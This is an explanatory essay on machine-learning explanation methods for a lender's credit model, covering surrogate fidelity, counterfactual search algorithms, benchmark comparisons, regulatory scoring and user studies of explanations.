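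Disclosure is a good answer to the objection about wrong decisions, but fidelity compares only outputs, so Bastani and colleagues go too far when they claim that a tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". If income and debt are always equal, a tree that tests only income has 100% fidelity to a model that tests both features and to one that tests only debt.

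High fidelity doesn't show that the tree has captured what makes the model accurate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied simple surrogates for regression neural networks. Some matched the network closely but lost its advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This can happen when the network's advantage comes from the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses.

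A disclosed fidelity figure also may not hold for inputs unlike those used to measure it. Suppose that among past applicants, income and debt were always either both acceptable or both unacceptable. A tree that tests only income has perfect fidelity on their records. A rejected applicant who reads it might raise her income, leave her debt unchanged and apply again. Her new application would be at (1, 0), where the tree predicts acceptance but the model rejects her. If the lender expects people to act on the tree, it should also measure fidelity on the applications they could submit next.

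## Counterfactual explanations and the algorithms that search for them

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the model's prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who earned £30,000 and was denied a loan, but would have got it with £45,000. This tells a rejected applicant what application the model would accept if she reapplies, provided the model hasn't changed by then. A surrogate tree can disagree with the model, but anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) describes this as an advantage over LIME.

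The target is the solution to an optimisation problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′ in *A* for which *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the counterfactual and *y*′ is the prediction the applicant wants. The distance *d* measures the size of the change. The set *A* contains the inputs allowed as answers, such as those that leave her age unchanged. Liao and Varshney say that algorithms of this kind often use "some notion of minimum changes". That notion doesn't define what to search for until someone specifies *d* and *A*.

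### Several correct answers

Suppose a model approves an applicant if the sum of her income (*x*₁) and savings (*x*₂), in units of 10,000, rises by at least 2, and distance is the total change in the two. She could raise her income by 2, raise her savings by 2, or raise each by 1. These changes, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), all have a distance of 2, as does any other way of splitting the 2 between income and savings. No smaller change leads to approval, so all of these are correct counterfactual explanations.

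When several counterfactuals are equally good, the one an exact algorithm recommends depends on how it searches. A linear-programming solver usually returns a corner of the set of best answers, here (2, 0) or (0, 2). Gradient descent that starts with equal changes to both features keeps them equal at every step and ends near (1, 1). Decision trees can tie in a similar way, but a tie between counterfactuals affects what the applicant does next.

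Two different counterfactuals can both be correct, unlike two different sets of Shapley values for the same game. The lender has to check whether each counterfactual is valid, meaning that the model gives the desired prediction for it, and how far its cost exceeds the minimum. In the example, (1.5, 1) is valid but its cost is 0.5 above the minimum, while (1.9, 0) has a low cost but is invalid.

Near-ties are more awkward than exact ties because a small error in minimizing the change can lead to completely different advice. If each unit of savings counted 1.01 times as much as a unit of income, the only best answer would be to raise savings by 1.98, which is a 1% smaller change than raising income by 2. An algorithm that came within 1% of the smallest change could still return the answer that raises only her income.

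Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals may often help more than the single closest one, because people differ in what they can change.

### What counts as close and acceptable

The choice of distance can break a tie. Under Euclidean (straight-line) distance, (1, 1) costs 1.41 and (2, 0) costs 2, so (1, 1) becomes the only best answer. The distance can also move the answer when there was no tie. Suppose 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ must rise by 4:

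| Change | Total change | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | **2** | 2 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | **1.79** |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Minimising total change favours changing only the feature with the most effect per unit. Minimising Euclidean distance spreads the change over both features because it penalises large changes more heavily. A program that returns (2, 0) and one that returns (1.6, 0.8) can both be exact, because they minimise different measures of change.

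Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters on real data. They trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then asked what each student would need for an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Only the distance differs between the rows:

| Distance | Grade average needed | Exam score needed |
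|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Total change, scaled by median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Without scaling, a one-point change in the grade average counts as much as a one-point change in the exam score, although grade averages vary over a much smaller range. The search therefore produced an impossible grade average. Wachter and colleagues recommend the version in the last row, which divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies. This version also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the answer easier to communicate.

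The constraints on the search matter as much as the distance. The network stored race as 0 or 1, but the unconstrained search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer answer. For both of the Black students in their example, that answer included changing their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's predictions depend on race. A lender writing to applicants should freeze such features, while an auditor looking for discrimination should let them vary.

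*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) argues for a further constraint, often called plausibility, which requires the counterfactual to resemble real cases. Without it, the closest accepted input may be a combination of features that nobody has. Models also tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, so an applicant who followed the advice might get the loan and then default.

Adding a constraint can only remove candidates, so the smallest possible distance stays the same or grows. In a comparison of algorithms, *PAR* (2026) reports that more plausible counterfactuals are often farther from the original input. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), which tested 8 algorithms on 140 datasets, finds that higher plausibility often reduces diversity too, especially when features are strongly related.

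### How the algorithms search

Wachter and colleagues turn the requirement on the prediction into a penalty and use gradient descent to minimise

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

They raise *λ* until the prediction is close enough to the desired one. For the example in which 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ must rise by 4, with squared Euclidean distance, the exact minimum for each *λ* is:

| *λ* | Change | Rise achieved |
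|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.33, 0.67) | 3.33 |
| 10 | (1.57, 0.78) | 3.92 |
| 100 | (1.60, 0.80) | 3.99 |

The answer approaches (1.6, 0.8) but always falls slightly short, so an applicant who followed it exactly would still be rejected. Software therefore has to aim slightly past the threshold. On a complicated model, the search can also get stuck at a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but worse than the best answer elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. The algorithm needs gradients, so it doesn't work on the lender's trees.

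DiCE, the algorithm by Mothilal and colleagues, searches for a set of *k* counterfactuals at once. It minimises

average prediction loss + *λ*₁ × average distance from *x* − *λ*₂ × det(*K*)

where det(*K*) is the determinant of a table with entries 1/(1 + distance between answers *i* and *j*). For two answers, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *δ*)², where *δ* is the distance between them. It is 0 for identical answers and 0.96 for (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are 4 apart in total change. DiCE thus makes use of the tie by showing the applicant both options. Its target is the best set, so an answer in the set may be further from her application than the nearest counterfactual.

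DiCE's prediction loss also differs from the squared penalty. Pushing the predicted probability to 1 would require needlessly large changes, so DiCE applies no penalty once the probability reaches about 73%. Users can limit each feature to a range. The search starts from random points and takes up to 5,000 gradient steps, but it does not guarantee that every counterfactual will be valid. The algorithm in the original paper requires a differentiable model, although Bodria and colleagues mark DiCE as model-agnostic.

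FACE looks for a route through past cases:

1. Join records in the data that lie close together, leaving out steps that nobody can take, such as getting younger.
2. Give each link a weight that increases with its length and with the sparsity of the data around it.
3. Mark as destinations the records that the model accepts with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, to find the route with the lowest total weight.

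In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues multiply each link's length by −log(density) to get its weight. A direct route of length 2 through a region with density 0.1 has a weight of 4.6, and a detour of length 3 through a region with density 0.5 has a weight of 2.1, so FACE takes the detour.

The algorithm needs the dataset, a distance function and usually a density estimate. It needs only the model's outputs, so the lender could use it with its trees. If the settings are strict, it may return nothing, and the user then has to relax them. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE's idea of a path and adds a Bayesian network, which models how the features depend on one another.

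If a developer can write the model as a set of constraints, a general-purpose solver can find a counterfactual and prove that none is better. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a toolkit by Ustun and colleagues that does this for linear models using integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The lender's trees could also be written as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each leaf. Mothilal and colleagues cite work by Russell that uses integer programming to find several different counterfactuals for linear models.

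The drawback is the running time, which can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, according to *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests on Boston housing data, the constraint-based algorithm ProPlace took 4.5 seconds on a linear model and 37 minutes on a small neural network.

### Constraints and search quality in a benchmark

Ahmed and colleagues compared 27 algorithms on four datasets, covering income, criminal justice, housing and credit. They ran each algorithm on up to 50 cases with an unfavourable prediction, on a laptop processor and mostly with the settings from the original papers. The table gives some results for a neural network trained on the credit data. Plausibility is the average distance from a counterfactual to the five nearest training records, so lower is better.

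| Algorithm | Valid answers | Features changed (of 20) | Euclidean distance | Plausibility | Time for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 7.9 | 0.165 | 0.213 | 38 s |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.083 | 0.323 | 349 s |
| FACE | 90% | 6.4 | 0.470 | 0.148 | 1.2 s |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.416 | 0.387 | 1.5 s |
| ProPlace | 100% | 6.2 | 0.646 | 0.128 | 91 s |
| RBR | 100% | 20.0 | 0.381 | 0.338 | 239 s |

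Wachter's algorithm failed in 30% of cases because its search missed valid answers that existed. DiCE found a valid answer for every applicant, and nothing in Wachter's target rules those answers out. Ahmed and colleagues also list both algorithms as able to keep chosen features fixed. On a linear model trained on the same data, Wachter's algorithm succeeded every time, with the shortest average distance of any algorithm tested. Ahmed and colleagues had no original code to work from, so the settings or the software may be at fault as much as the algorithm.

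Wachter's average distance of 0.165 also makes the method look better than it is, because the average leaves out failures, and the applicants it failed on probably needed the largest changes. Ahmed and colleagues write that the method consistently runs in under a second, which is true of their linear models but not of the network in the table.

FACE's distance is longer mostly because of its constraints. It can only return a real record, so it cannot stop just past the model's threshold as Wachter's algorithm does, but its answers lie closer to the data. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path in any graph of this kind, so FACE probably failed because no acceptable record was reachable, which a better search would not fix. ProPlace also allows a longer distance to make its answers more plausible, and it requires them to stay valid if the model changes slightly.

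CoGS changes one or two features, while the other methods in the table change at least six. This suits an applicant who can only manage one change at a time, but CoGS produces the least plausible counterfactuals of any method in the table.

DiCE's distance is harder to interpret, because FACE's answers would also have been valid for DiCE and were, on average, less than half as far from the applicants. If DiCE returned several answers per applicant, its diversity term would explain part of the gap. If it returned only one, that term would be constant, and the gap would suggest a weak search or badly chosen weights.

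Another result suggests that DiCE's settings varied. On the criminal-justice data with a linear model, its average distance was 0.348 in the main experiment but 1.245 in a separate check over four random samples of cases. The standard deviation in the check was only 0.079. Ahmed and colleagues fairly describe the variation across the samples as minor, but variation that small doesn't account for the difference from the main experiment.

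RBR, which searches a local approximation of the model, looks better than FACE on distance and validity, but it changed all 20 features on average, apparently including sex and age group, which the benchmark treats as impossible to change. If so, RBR was solving an easier problem, and many of its answers would be useless to an applicant.

The published results are less extensive for random forests, the lender's type of model. They cover only Feature Tweak, which changes features to satisfy the tests on a path through a tree. It found a valid counterfactual for every applicant in the credit data, at an average distance of 0.114, but took more than 11 hours for 50 applicants, or nearly 14 minutes each.

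To measure search quality properly, a benchmark would need the minimum distance possible under each algorithm's constraints. An exact solver could compute this minimum for small models. The lender could then see how much of FACE's distance of 0.470 was unavoidable, given that it must return a real record.

In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran a second benchmark of 14 algorithms on 18 datasets. They also found that no algorithm was best at everything, and that Wachter's algorithm gave counterfactuals that were close to the original input but could fall in regions with little data. The two benchmarks' results differ for C-CHVAE, which searches a compressed representation of the data learned by a neural network. Furman and colleagues rate its counterfactuals among the most plausible, but it was third worst of 25 on plausibility in Ahmed and colleagues' results for the credit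 network.

The two teams used different software and models, which may explain some of this. They also measured different things. Furman and colleagues trained a model to estimate how probable each answer is, while Ahmed and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest records. An answer can score well on the first measure and badly on the second if it lies in a broad region where the estimated probability is high but the records are far apart.

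## Comparing algorithms and choosing among them

The two counterfactual benchmarks rated C-CHVAE differently partly because they measured plausibility in different ways. The word "performance" is similarly ambiguous throughout the field. It can mean an algorithm's accuracy, how closely it imitates the model, how consistently it repeats its answers, how fast it runs or how much it helps people. A good result on one of these doesn't imply a good result on the others.

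### Five kinds of performance

| Measure | Algorithms with the same target | Different targets or methods |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Ranks them directly | No common scale |
| Fidelity | Ranks surrogates of the same form and size on the same inputs | Compares only explanations that make predictions, such as trees and rules |
| Stability | Ranks them only if their errors are similar | No common scale |
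| Run time | Ranks them at equal error | Compares their cost but not their worth |
| Usefulness to people | Shows only the effects of error, speed and presentation | Compares them for a stated user and task |

Estimation error is the clearest measure when the correct answer is computable. The Shapley benchmarks could rank Tree MSR above KernelSHAP because both estimate the same values. But there is no way to tell whether missing a Shapley value by 0.05 on the log-odds scale is a larger error than returning a counterfactual that requires an income 500 higher than necessary.

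Comparing algorithms' run times is of little use without also comparing their errors. Suppose algorithm A takes one second and has a standard error of 0.05, while algorithm B takes two seconds and has a standard error of 0.02. If the error comes from random sampling, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the run time, so A would need about six seconds to reach a standard error of 0.02. B is therefore the better choice for a lender that needs that accuracy.

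An algorithm can be stable without being accurate, as with DeepLIFT. Sokol and Flach distinguish two properties that are both often called stability. They call an algorithm stable if it gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input, and consistent if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. More samples usually improve stability in this sense. Consistency isn't always desirable, because a model may treat two similar applicants very differently, and accurate explanations should then differ too.

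Fidelity applies only to explanations that predict the model's output. It works for comparing a surrogate tree with a set of rules, but not for comparing LIME with KernelSHAP, because KernelSHAP's attribution scores can be correct even when its linear fit is poor.

Many papers compare feature-importance algorithms with a deletion test, which replaces the top-ranked features and measures how far the model's output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the result depends strongly on the replacement values. Choosing these values amounts to choosing a removal rule, so the test tends to favour algorithms that use the same rule.

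Usefulness is the only one of the five measures that can show whether a bar chart or a counterfactual serves the lender's applicants better. It is also the most expensive to assess, because it requires people and a realistic task.

### FAMeX and the accuracy of retrained classifiers

Ghosh, Das and Chakrabarti (2026), in *A New Technique for AI Explainability using Feature Association Map*, present an algorithm called FAMeX and report that it outperforms SHAP and permutation importance. FAMeX scores features in three steps:

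1. Calculate each feature's mutual information with the outcome, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Divide it by the average over all features.
2. Grade each feature by its overlap with the others. A feature gets grade 1 if all its correlations are below 0.67. It gets grade 3 if it has a correlation above 0.9 with at least one feature, or above 0.67 with three or more. The rest get grade 2.
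3. Divide the result of step 1 by the square of the grade, after scaling that square by the average grade.

A feature with a near copy therefore needs nine times as much mutual information as an unduplicated feature to get the same score. This penalty applies to both copies, so a strict cut-off could remove both and lose the information they share.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the three algorithms by keeping the top 30% of features from each ranking, training new classifiers on those features alone, and measuring the classifiers' accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy over eight public datasets.

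| Classifier | FAMeX | Permutation importance | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 77.0% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 80.2% | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 76.9% | 65.1% | 71.3% |
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 70.0% | 70.4% |

The paper prints an average of 75.1% for permutation importance with decision trees, but the eight results behind it average 70.0%.

These results suggest that FAMeX is good at feature selection, choosing a small set of inputs for training a new model. SHAP and permutation importance instead describe an existing model. In the copied-feature example, permutation importance correctly ranks *x*₂ last because the model ignores it. But the ranking would fail the accuracy test, because a new classifier trained on *x*₂ alone would be perfect.

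Something similar may have happened on one of the breast cancer datasets. A support vector machine was 92.9% accurate when trained on the features that permutation importance ranked lowest, 85.2% accurate with those it ranked highest, and 91.8% accurate with FAMeX's top choices. Many measurements in this dataset, such as the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus, are nearly interchangeable. That is a more likely reason for the reversal than a flaw in permutation importance, although Ghosh and colleagues treat such reversals as evidence against both permutation importance and SHAP.

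A more basic objection is that FAMeX never runs the model. Its only input is the dataset, so it would give the same scores for the lender's model as for one that ignores debt. It would also fail a common sanity check, which randomises a model's weights to see whether the explanation changes. FAMeX summarises the data, which could help a lender decide what information to collect, but it does not explain a model.

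A fair test would compare FAMeX with other feature-selection algorithms. The experiment is also hard to interpret as a test of SHAP, because Ghosh and colleagues don't say which model SHAP explained or which version of SHAP they used. The SHAP scores they report for one dataset are all whole numbers from 1 to 10, which look more like ranks or counts than average Shapley values.

### Scores against the EU AI Act

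The European Union's AI Act requires several kinds of explanation for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten explainers from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combines the scores for each set of duties under the Act. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the three researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

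For Article 86, the total is the average of three parts: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Each score is divided by 5, and resistance to adversarial manipulation counts half as much as stability because the researchers read the law as only partly requiring it. DiCE, for example, gets:

- faithfulness: (5/5 + 3/5) / 2 = 0.8
- robustness: (1 × 1/5 + 0.5 × 4/5) / 1.5 = 0.4
- complexity: 4/5 = 0.8

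The average is 0.67. SHAP scores highest at 0.80, followed by Anchors at 0.68. The paper lists RuleSHAP, which extracts rules using SHAP values, third at 0.67, but the same calculation also gives 0.67 for DiCE and the contrastive explanations method (CEM).

The ten rows mix methods and algorithms. "Decision trees" is a method with many algorithms, "LIME" and "DiCE" are algorithms, and "SHAP" could refer to several things. The reasons given for individual scores show that the scores also describe different levels.

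| Score | Reason given | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, level of detail: 5 | Each leaf gives a fine-grained explanation | The method |
| SHAP, no false positives: 5 | Only contributing features get credit, if the values are exact | The target, under some removal rules |
| DiCE, stability: 1 | Counterfactuals change from run to run | The algorithm |
| LIME, stability: 1 | Results are extremely sensitive to sampling | The algorithm and its number of samples |
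| Decision trees, no false positives: 2 | Unpruned trees overfit | A setting |

SHAP's top score for avoiding false positives is correct under the marginal rule but not under the conditional rule, which can assign importance to features the model doesn't use. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful than exact values, but the table has only one row for all of them.

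Stability is even less clear. The paper defines it as giving similar explanations for similar inputs, but justifies several low scores by citing random variation between runs on the same input. It gives decision trees a 1 because small changes in the data can alter them.

Swapping the algorithm can therefore change a method's ranking. Suppose a developer replaced DiCE's random search with a solver that always returns the same counterfactuals, and this raised its stability score from 1 to 4. The robustness part would rise to 0.8 and the total to 0.80, level with SHAP, but the applicant would still receive the same kind of explanation. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not affect their ranking. They did not test changes to the property scores, which matter more in this example.

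The paper describes its totals as indicators, not proof of compliance, and says they assume careful implementation. They are a reasonable starting point for discussions between lawyers and engineers. They do not show that SHAP suits a lender's applicant better than a counterfactual, because none of the seven properties concerns the applicant's question.

### Planted explanations

Another way to compare algorithms is to create data for which the right explanation is known. Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) took this approach in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* after LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations on a mushroom dataset. The two algorithms gave different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms (39%), and nothing in the data showed which was right.

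The artificial data come from a formal grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols. A string is positive if its construction uses some rule more than a set number of times, and the symbols produced by that rule are the correct explanation. For example, one grammar builds 11000000 from the pair 11 and three pairs of 00. If the threshold is two uses, the three pairs of 00 make the string positive, and the six zeros are the explanation. The explanation's position varies between strings, so an algorithm can't score well by always choosing the same features.

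Yalcin and colleagues trained random forests on such strings, explained the positive strings that the forests classified correctly, and measured what share of each algorithm's top six or eight symbols belonged to the planted explanation. TreeSHAP did better than LIME in all three experiments:

| Experiment | TreeSHAP's average lead over LIME |
|---|---|
| Datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 strings | 26% |
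| Strings of 20 to 35 symbols, with grammars of varying complexity | 37% |
| Strings of 25 symbols, with four possible symbols instead of two | 49% |

This is better evidence about explanations than the FAMeX experiment, because both algorithms explained the same trained model. It also allows a comparison between different targets, because it tests how well each algorithm identifies the symbols that made a string positive.

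However, the planted explanation describes the rule that labelled the data, and the forest may have learned something else. Suppose most training strings that begin with 11 happen to be positive, and the forest relies on that pattern. An exact explanation of its prediction for 11000000 would then highlight the opening 11 and be scored as wrong on the benchmark. Yalcin and colleagues explain only correct predictions, but a forest can predict correctly without having learned the labelling rule. Consistent with this concern, the accuracy of their explanations rose with the performance of the forest, with a correlation of 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME.

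A developer could reduce the problem by checking whether the forest has learned the rule. There are only about a million binary strings of length 20, so the developer can run the forest on every one that the grammar can produce. It is safer to write the model by hand, as with *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, so that its correct Shapley values are known in advance. The experiment by Yalcin and colleagues is a good test of whether a feature-importance algorithm recovers the rule behind the data, but a lender that needs to explain its model's decisions should test explanation algorithms on a hand-written model.

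### Documents for describing and choosing explanations

A lender rarely has time to run such experiments on every candidate, so researchers have proposed standard documents that record what each one does. The fact sheets by Sokol and Flach group their entries into five dimensions:

- functional requirements, such as the types of model and data an algorithm accepts
- operational requirements, such as the knowledge users need
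- usability, such as how closely an explanation matches the model
- safety, such as how much private data it could reveal
- validation, meaning the experiments or user studies behind it

Sokol and Flach's most useful proposal is that each entry in a fact sheet should state whether it describes the theory, the software or both, because software can lack a property that the method has in theory. For example, counterfactual explanations suit a conversation in theory, because an applicant who can't reduce her debt could ask for a different answer, but she can't do this with a program that returns one fixed answer. Similarly, a single entry for "adds up correctly" would leave out TreeSHAP's rounding errors on deep trees. Sokol and Flach also recommend giving each sheet a version number. Anyone familiar with a tool can fill in its sheet.

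*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) argues that fact sheets mix the properties of an explanation tool with the needs of its users. Privacy, for example, may mean hiding the model, other customers' records or particular features. A general entry on privacy is too vague to use, and a specific one applies to only one project. The paper therefore proposes an "ID card" for the tool and a separate needs card for the user. The ID card includes whether the algorithm is exact or heuristic, how closely it follows the model and how much its output varies at random. A questionnaire helps fill in the needs card, with questions such as whether the user wants to know how to change the decision.

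Separating the two cards is an improvement because it matches the division between choosing what to tell the user and choosing how to compute it. But an expert still has to match the cards for each project, and Vermeire and colleagues say that no general mapping exists. The ID card also has no entry for the quantity an algorithm computes. Its "explanation target" entry records only whether the explanation concerns data, a model or a prediction, as in the fact sheets. The two options of TreeSHAP could therefore have identical cards marked "exact", although they compute different values.

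Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, offer a quicker route. They describe AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an open-source toolkit from IBM, and a decision tree for choosing among its algorithms. The tree's questions include whether to explain data or a model, whether the explanation is local or global, and whether it should use features or similar cases. Three users at a bank reach different answers:

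| User | What the user wants | Recommended algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Similar past applicants, to check a recommendation | ProtoDash |
| Rejected applicant | Reasons for the rejection and what to change | CEM |
| Bank executive | The model's overall behaviour | ProfWeight |

This tree is easy to follow, but it puts LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations under the same branch, so it can't help a designer choose between feature scores and a counterfactual. Its recommendations also depend on what the toolkit contains.

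None of the questions concerns the type of model, either. The toolkit's software classes CEM as a "white-box" explainer, a type that generally needs access to a model's internals, such as its loss function. ProfWeight uses a complex neural network to improve a simpler model, so neither algorithm is an obvious fit for the lender's boosted trees. For the executive, Arya and colleagues also suggest training BRCG, which learns a short set of rules, on the model's predictions. This would work with any model. Sovrano and colleagues list CEM as model-agnostic, so a lender that relied on their table could choose an algorithm whose software does not accept its model.

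The ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers the entries the other documents lack. It applies only to explanations that divide a prediction among features, and is meant for reporting a result rather than choosing an algorithm. Its items include the model output, the reference data and the removal rule, which together define most of the target. Other items cover the number of samples, the random seeds and the known weaknesses.

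| Document | User's question | Target | Theory or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact sheets | Intended uses and audience | No entry | Stated for each entry |
| ID cards | On a separate card | No entry | Code, inputs and outputs |
| AIX360 decision tree | Through its branches | No entry | No entry |
| Reporting checklist | Left to the reader | Detailed | Samples and seeds, but no software version |

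The checklist includes a completed example for a credit-risk model with 14 features. It uses interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records drawn from the training data and reports "no sampling error". This is true only relative to those 1,000 records, which are themselves a sample. The example also reports an infidelity of 0.012, which measures how well the scores predict the changes in output caused by adding random noise to the input. Exact Shapley values don't have to minimise infidelity, so this figure doesn't measure their estimation error either.

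### A worked choice for the lender

Suppose the lender wants to improve its rejection letters. It can combine the best parts of these documents, and it has the boosted-tree model with three features and the records of 10,000 past applicants.

Choosing an explanation method starts with the user's question. For a lender's letter explaining a decision to an applicant, two questions from the needs questionnaire seem relevant, and they require different methods. One asks which features contributed most to the decision, and the other asks how the applicant could change it. The letter must give the main reasons for the decision, so the lender chooses local feature importance, which scores each feature's contribution. If applicants also want advice, the lender can add a counterfactual, but should not present the feature scores as advice.

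The lender then defines its target, which is to explain how each figure entered into the model moved this applicant's score from the average for all past applicants. This target suggests Shapley values with the marginal rule and the 10,000 past applicants as the reference data. The lender chooses log-odds as the output because the model adds up its trees' outputs on that scale.

Access to the model narrows the choice of algorithm. The lender owns the trees, so it can use interventional TreeSHAP. LIME and path-dependent TreeSHAP compute different quantities, and gradient methods don't help because the trees' gradients are zero almost everywhere. A lender that rented its model through an online service would see only the outputs. It could use exact enumeration with three features, or KernelSHAP with thirty.

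The first version of the letter used 100 past applicants as background data and gave −1.1 for debt and −0.9 for income. Suppose the gap between the two contributions has a standard deviation of 1.5 across background applicants. With 100 applicants, the standard error of the gap is 0.15, so the observed gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Using all 10,000 past applicants removes this error but takes about 100 times as long. An explanation that took 0.02 seconds would then take 2 seconds, which is acceptable for a letter.

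Suppose the new results are:

| | Average output | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 background applicants | 1.20 | −0.90 | −1.10 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| All 10,000 | 1.23 | −1.02 | −1.00 | +0.19 | −0.60 |

Each row adds up to the model's output, so checking the total would not have revealed the problem. Income and debt matter almost equally, and the letter should give both reasons without suggesting that one mattered more.

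The lender still needs to check that the software computes its target correctly, and can do so with exact enumeration, which has the same target but uses none of TreeSHAP's code. With eight groups of features and 10,000 background applicants, exact enumeration takes 80,000 model runs per explanation, or 80 seconds at a thousand runs per second. Checking 50 applicants would take just over an hour, and the results should match TreeSHAP's except for rounding. With 14 features, the check would take about 45 hours per applicant. The lender could instead run both algorithms with the same 100 background applicants, which would take about 27 minutes per applicant and would still expose a programming error or a wrong setting.

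Finally, the lender should check whether applicants understand the letter, for example by showing them a draft and asking whether paying off a certain debt would guarantee approval. Anyone who answers yes has mistaken the debt's contribution to the decision for advice on how to get approved, so the wording needs to change.

The internal record could then read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which figures lowered this applicant's score most? |
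| Method | Local feature importance |
| Target | Shapley values of the log-odds output, with the marginal rule and all 10,000 past applicants |
| Algorithm | Interventional TreeSHAP |
| Implementation | Package versions, settings, hardware and the date of the background data |
| Error check | Largest difference from exact enumeration for 50 applicants |
| Run time | 2 seconds per explanation |
| Known limits | Income and debt are correlated, so some background combinations are unrealistic; scores are not advice |
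| User test | Share of applicants who interpreted the letter correctly |

If an auditor later gets different scores for the same applicant, this record shows where to look. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both explanations use the same output and features, then comparing removal rules and reference data, and finally measuring the approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these steps needs another explanation.

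### Do users care about the target?

A sceptic could object that applicants need a helpful explanation and don't care whether it estimates a marginal or a conditional Shapley value. Research on users partly supports this. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of user studies written in 2022, Ma (2024) says that an explanation's effectiveness depends on who receives it, including their knowledge, role and goals. Ma adds that there are many algorithms but still few successful real-world examples, and suggests that researchers' designs may not match how users perceive them.

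Some studies suggest that people may benefit from a less precise explanation. Sokol and Flach cite work by Kulesza and colleagues on the trade-off between how truthful an explanation is to the model and how much of the model's behaviour it covers. Kulesza and colleagues found that both mattered, but favoured coverage when a designer couldn't have both. Other researchers found that the right balance depends on the application. Sokol and Flach also cite research showing that people tend to prefer simple explanations with few causes.

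This evidence is a good reason not to choose an explanation on accuracy alone. The lender's applicants don't need to see "−1.02", and a letter that says "your income and your debt counted about equally against you" is probably better. But that sentence helps only if it is true, and the lender can't know that without defining "counted against you" and checking the calculation.

User ratings can't replace this check. Sokol and Flach mention research in which merely presenting an explanation made people more likely to believe it. They also mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand something better than they do. An applicant can't inspect the model, so she may rate a false explanation highly if she finds it clear and convincing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on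 real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. The resulting explanations hid the discrimination, yet participants in a user study could still rate them as very helpful.

A better user study would give people a task with a known answer, such as using an explanation to predict how the model would respond to a changed application. The researcher could then compare their predictions with the model's real output. A control group could receive the same bar charts with the scores shuffled among the features. If both groups rated the charts equally helpful, the ratings would reflect the presentation and not the content.
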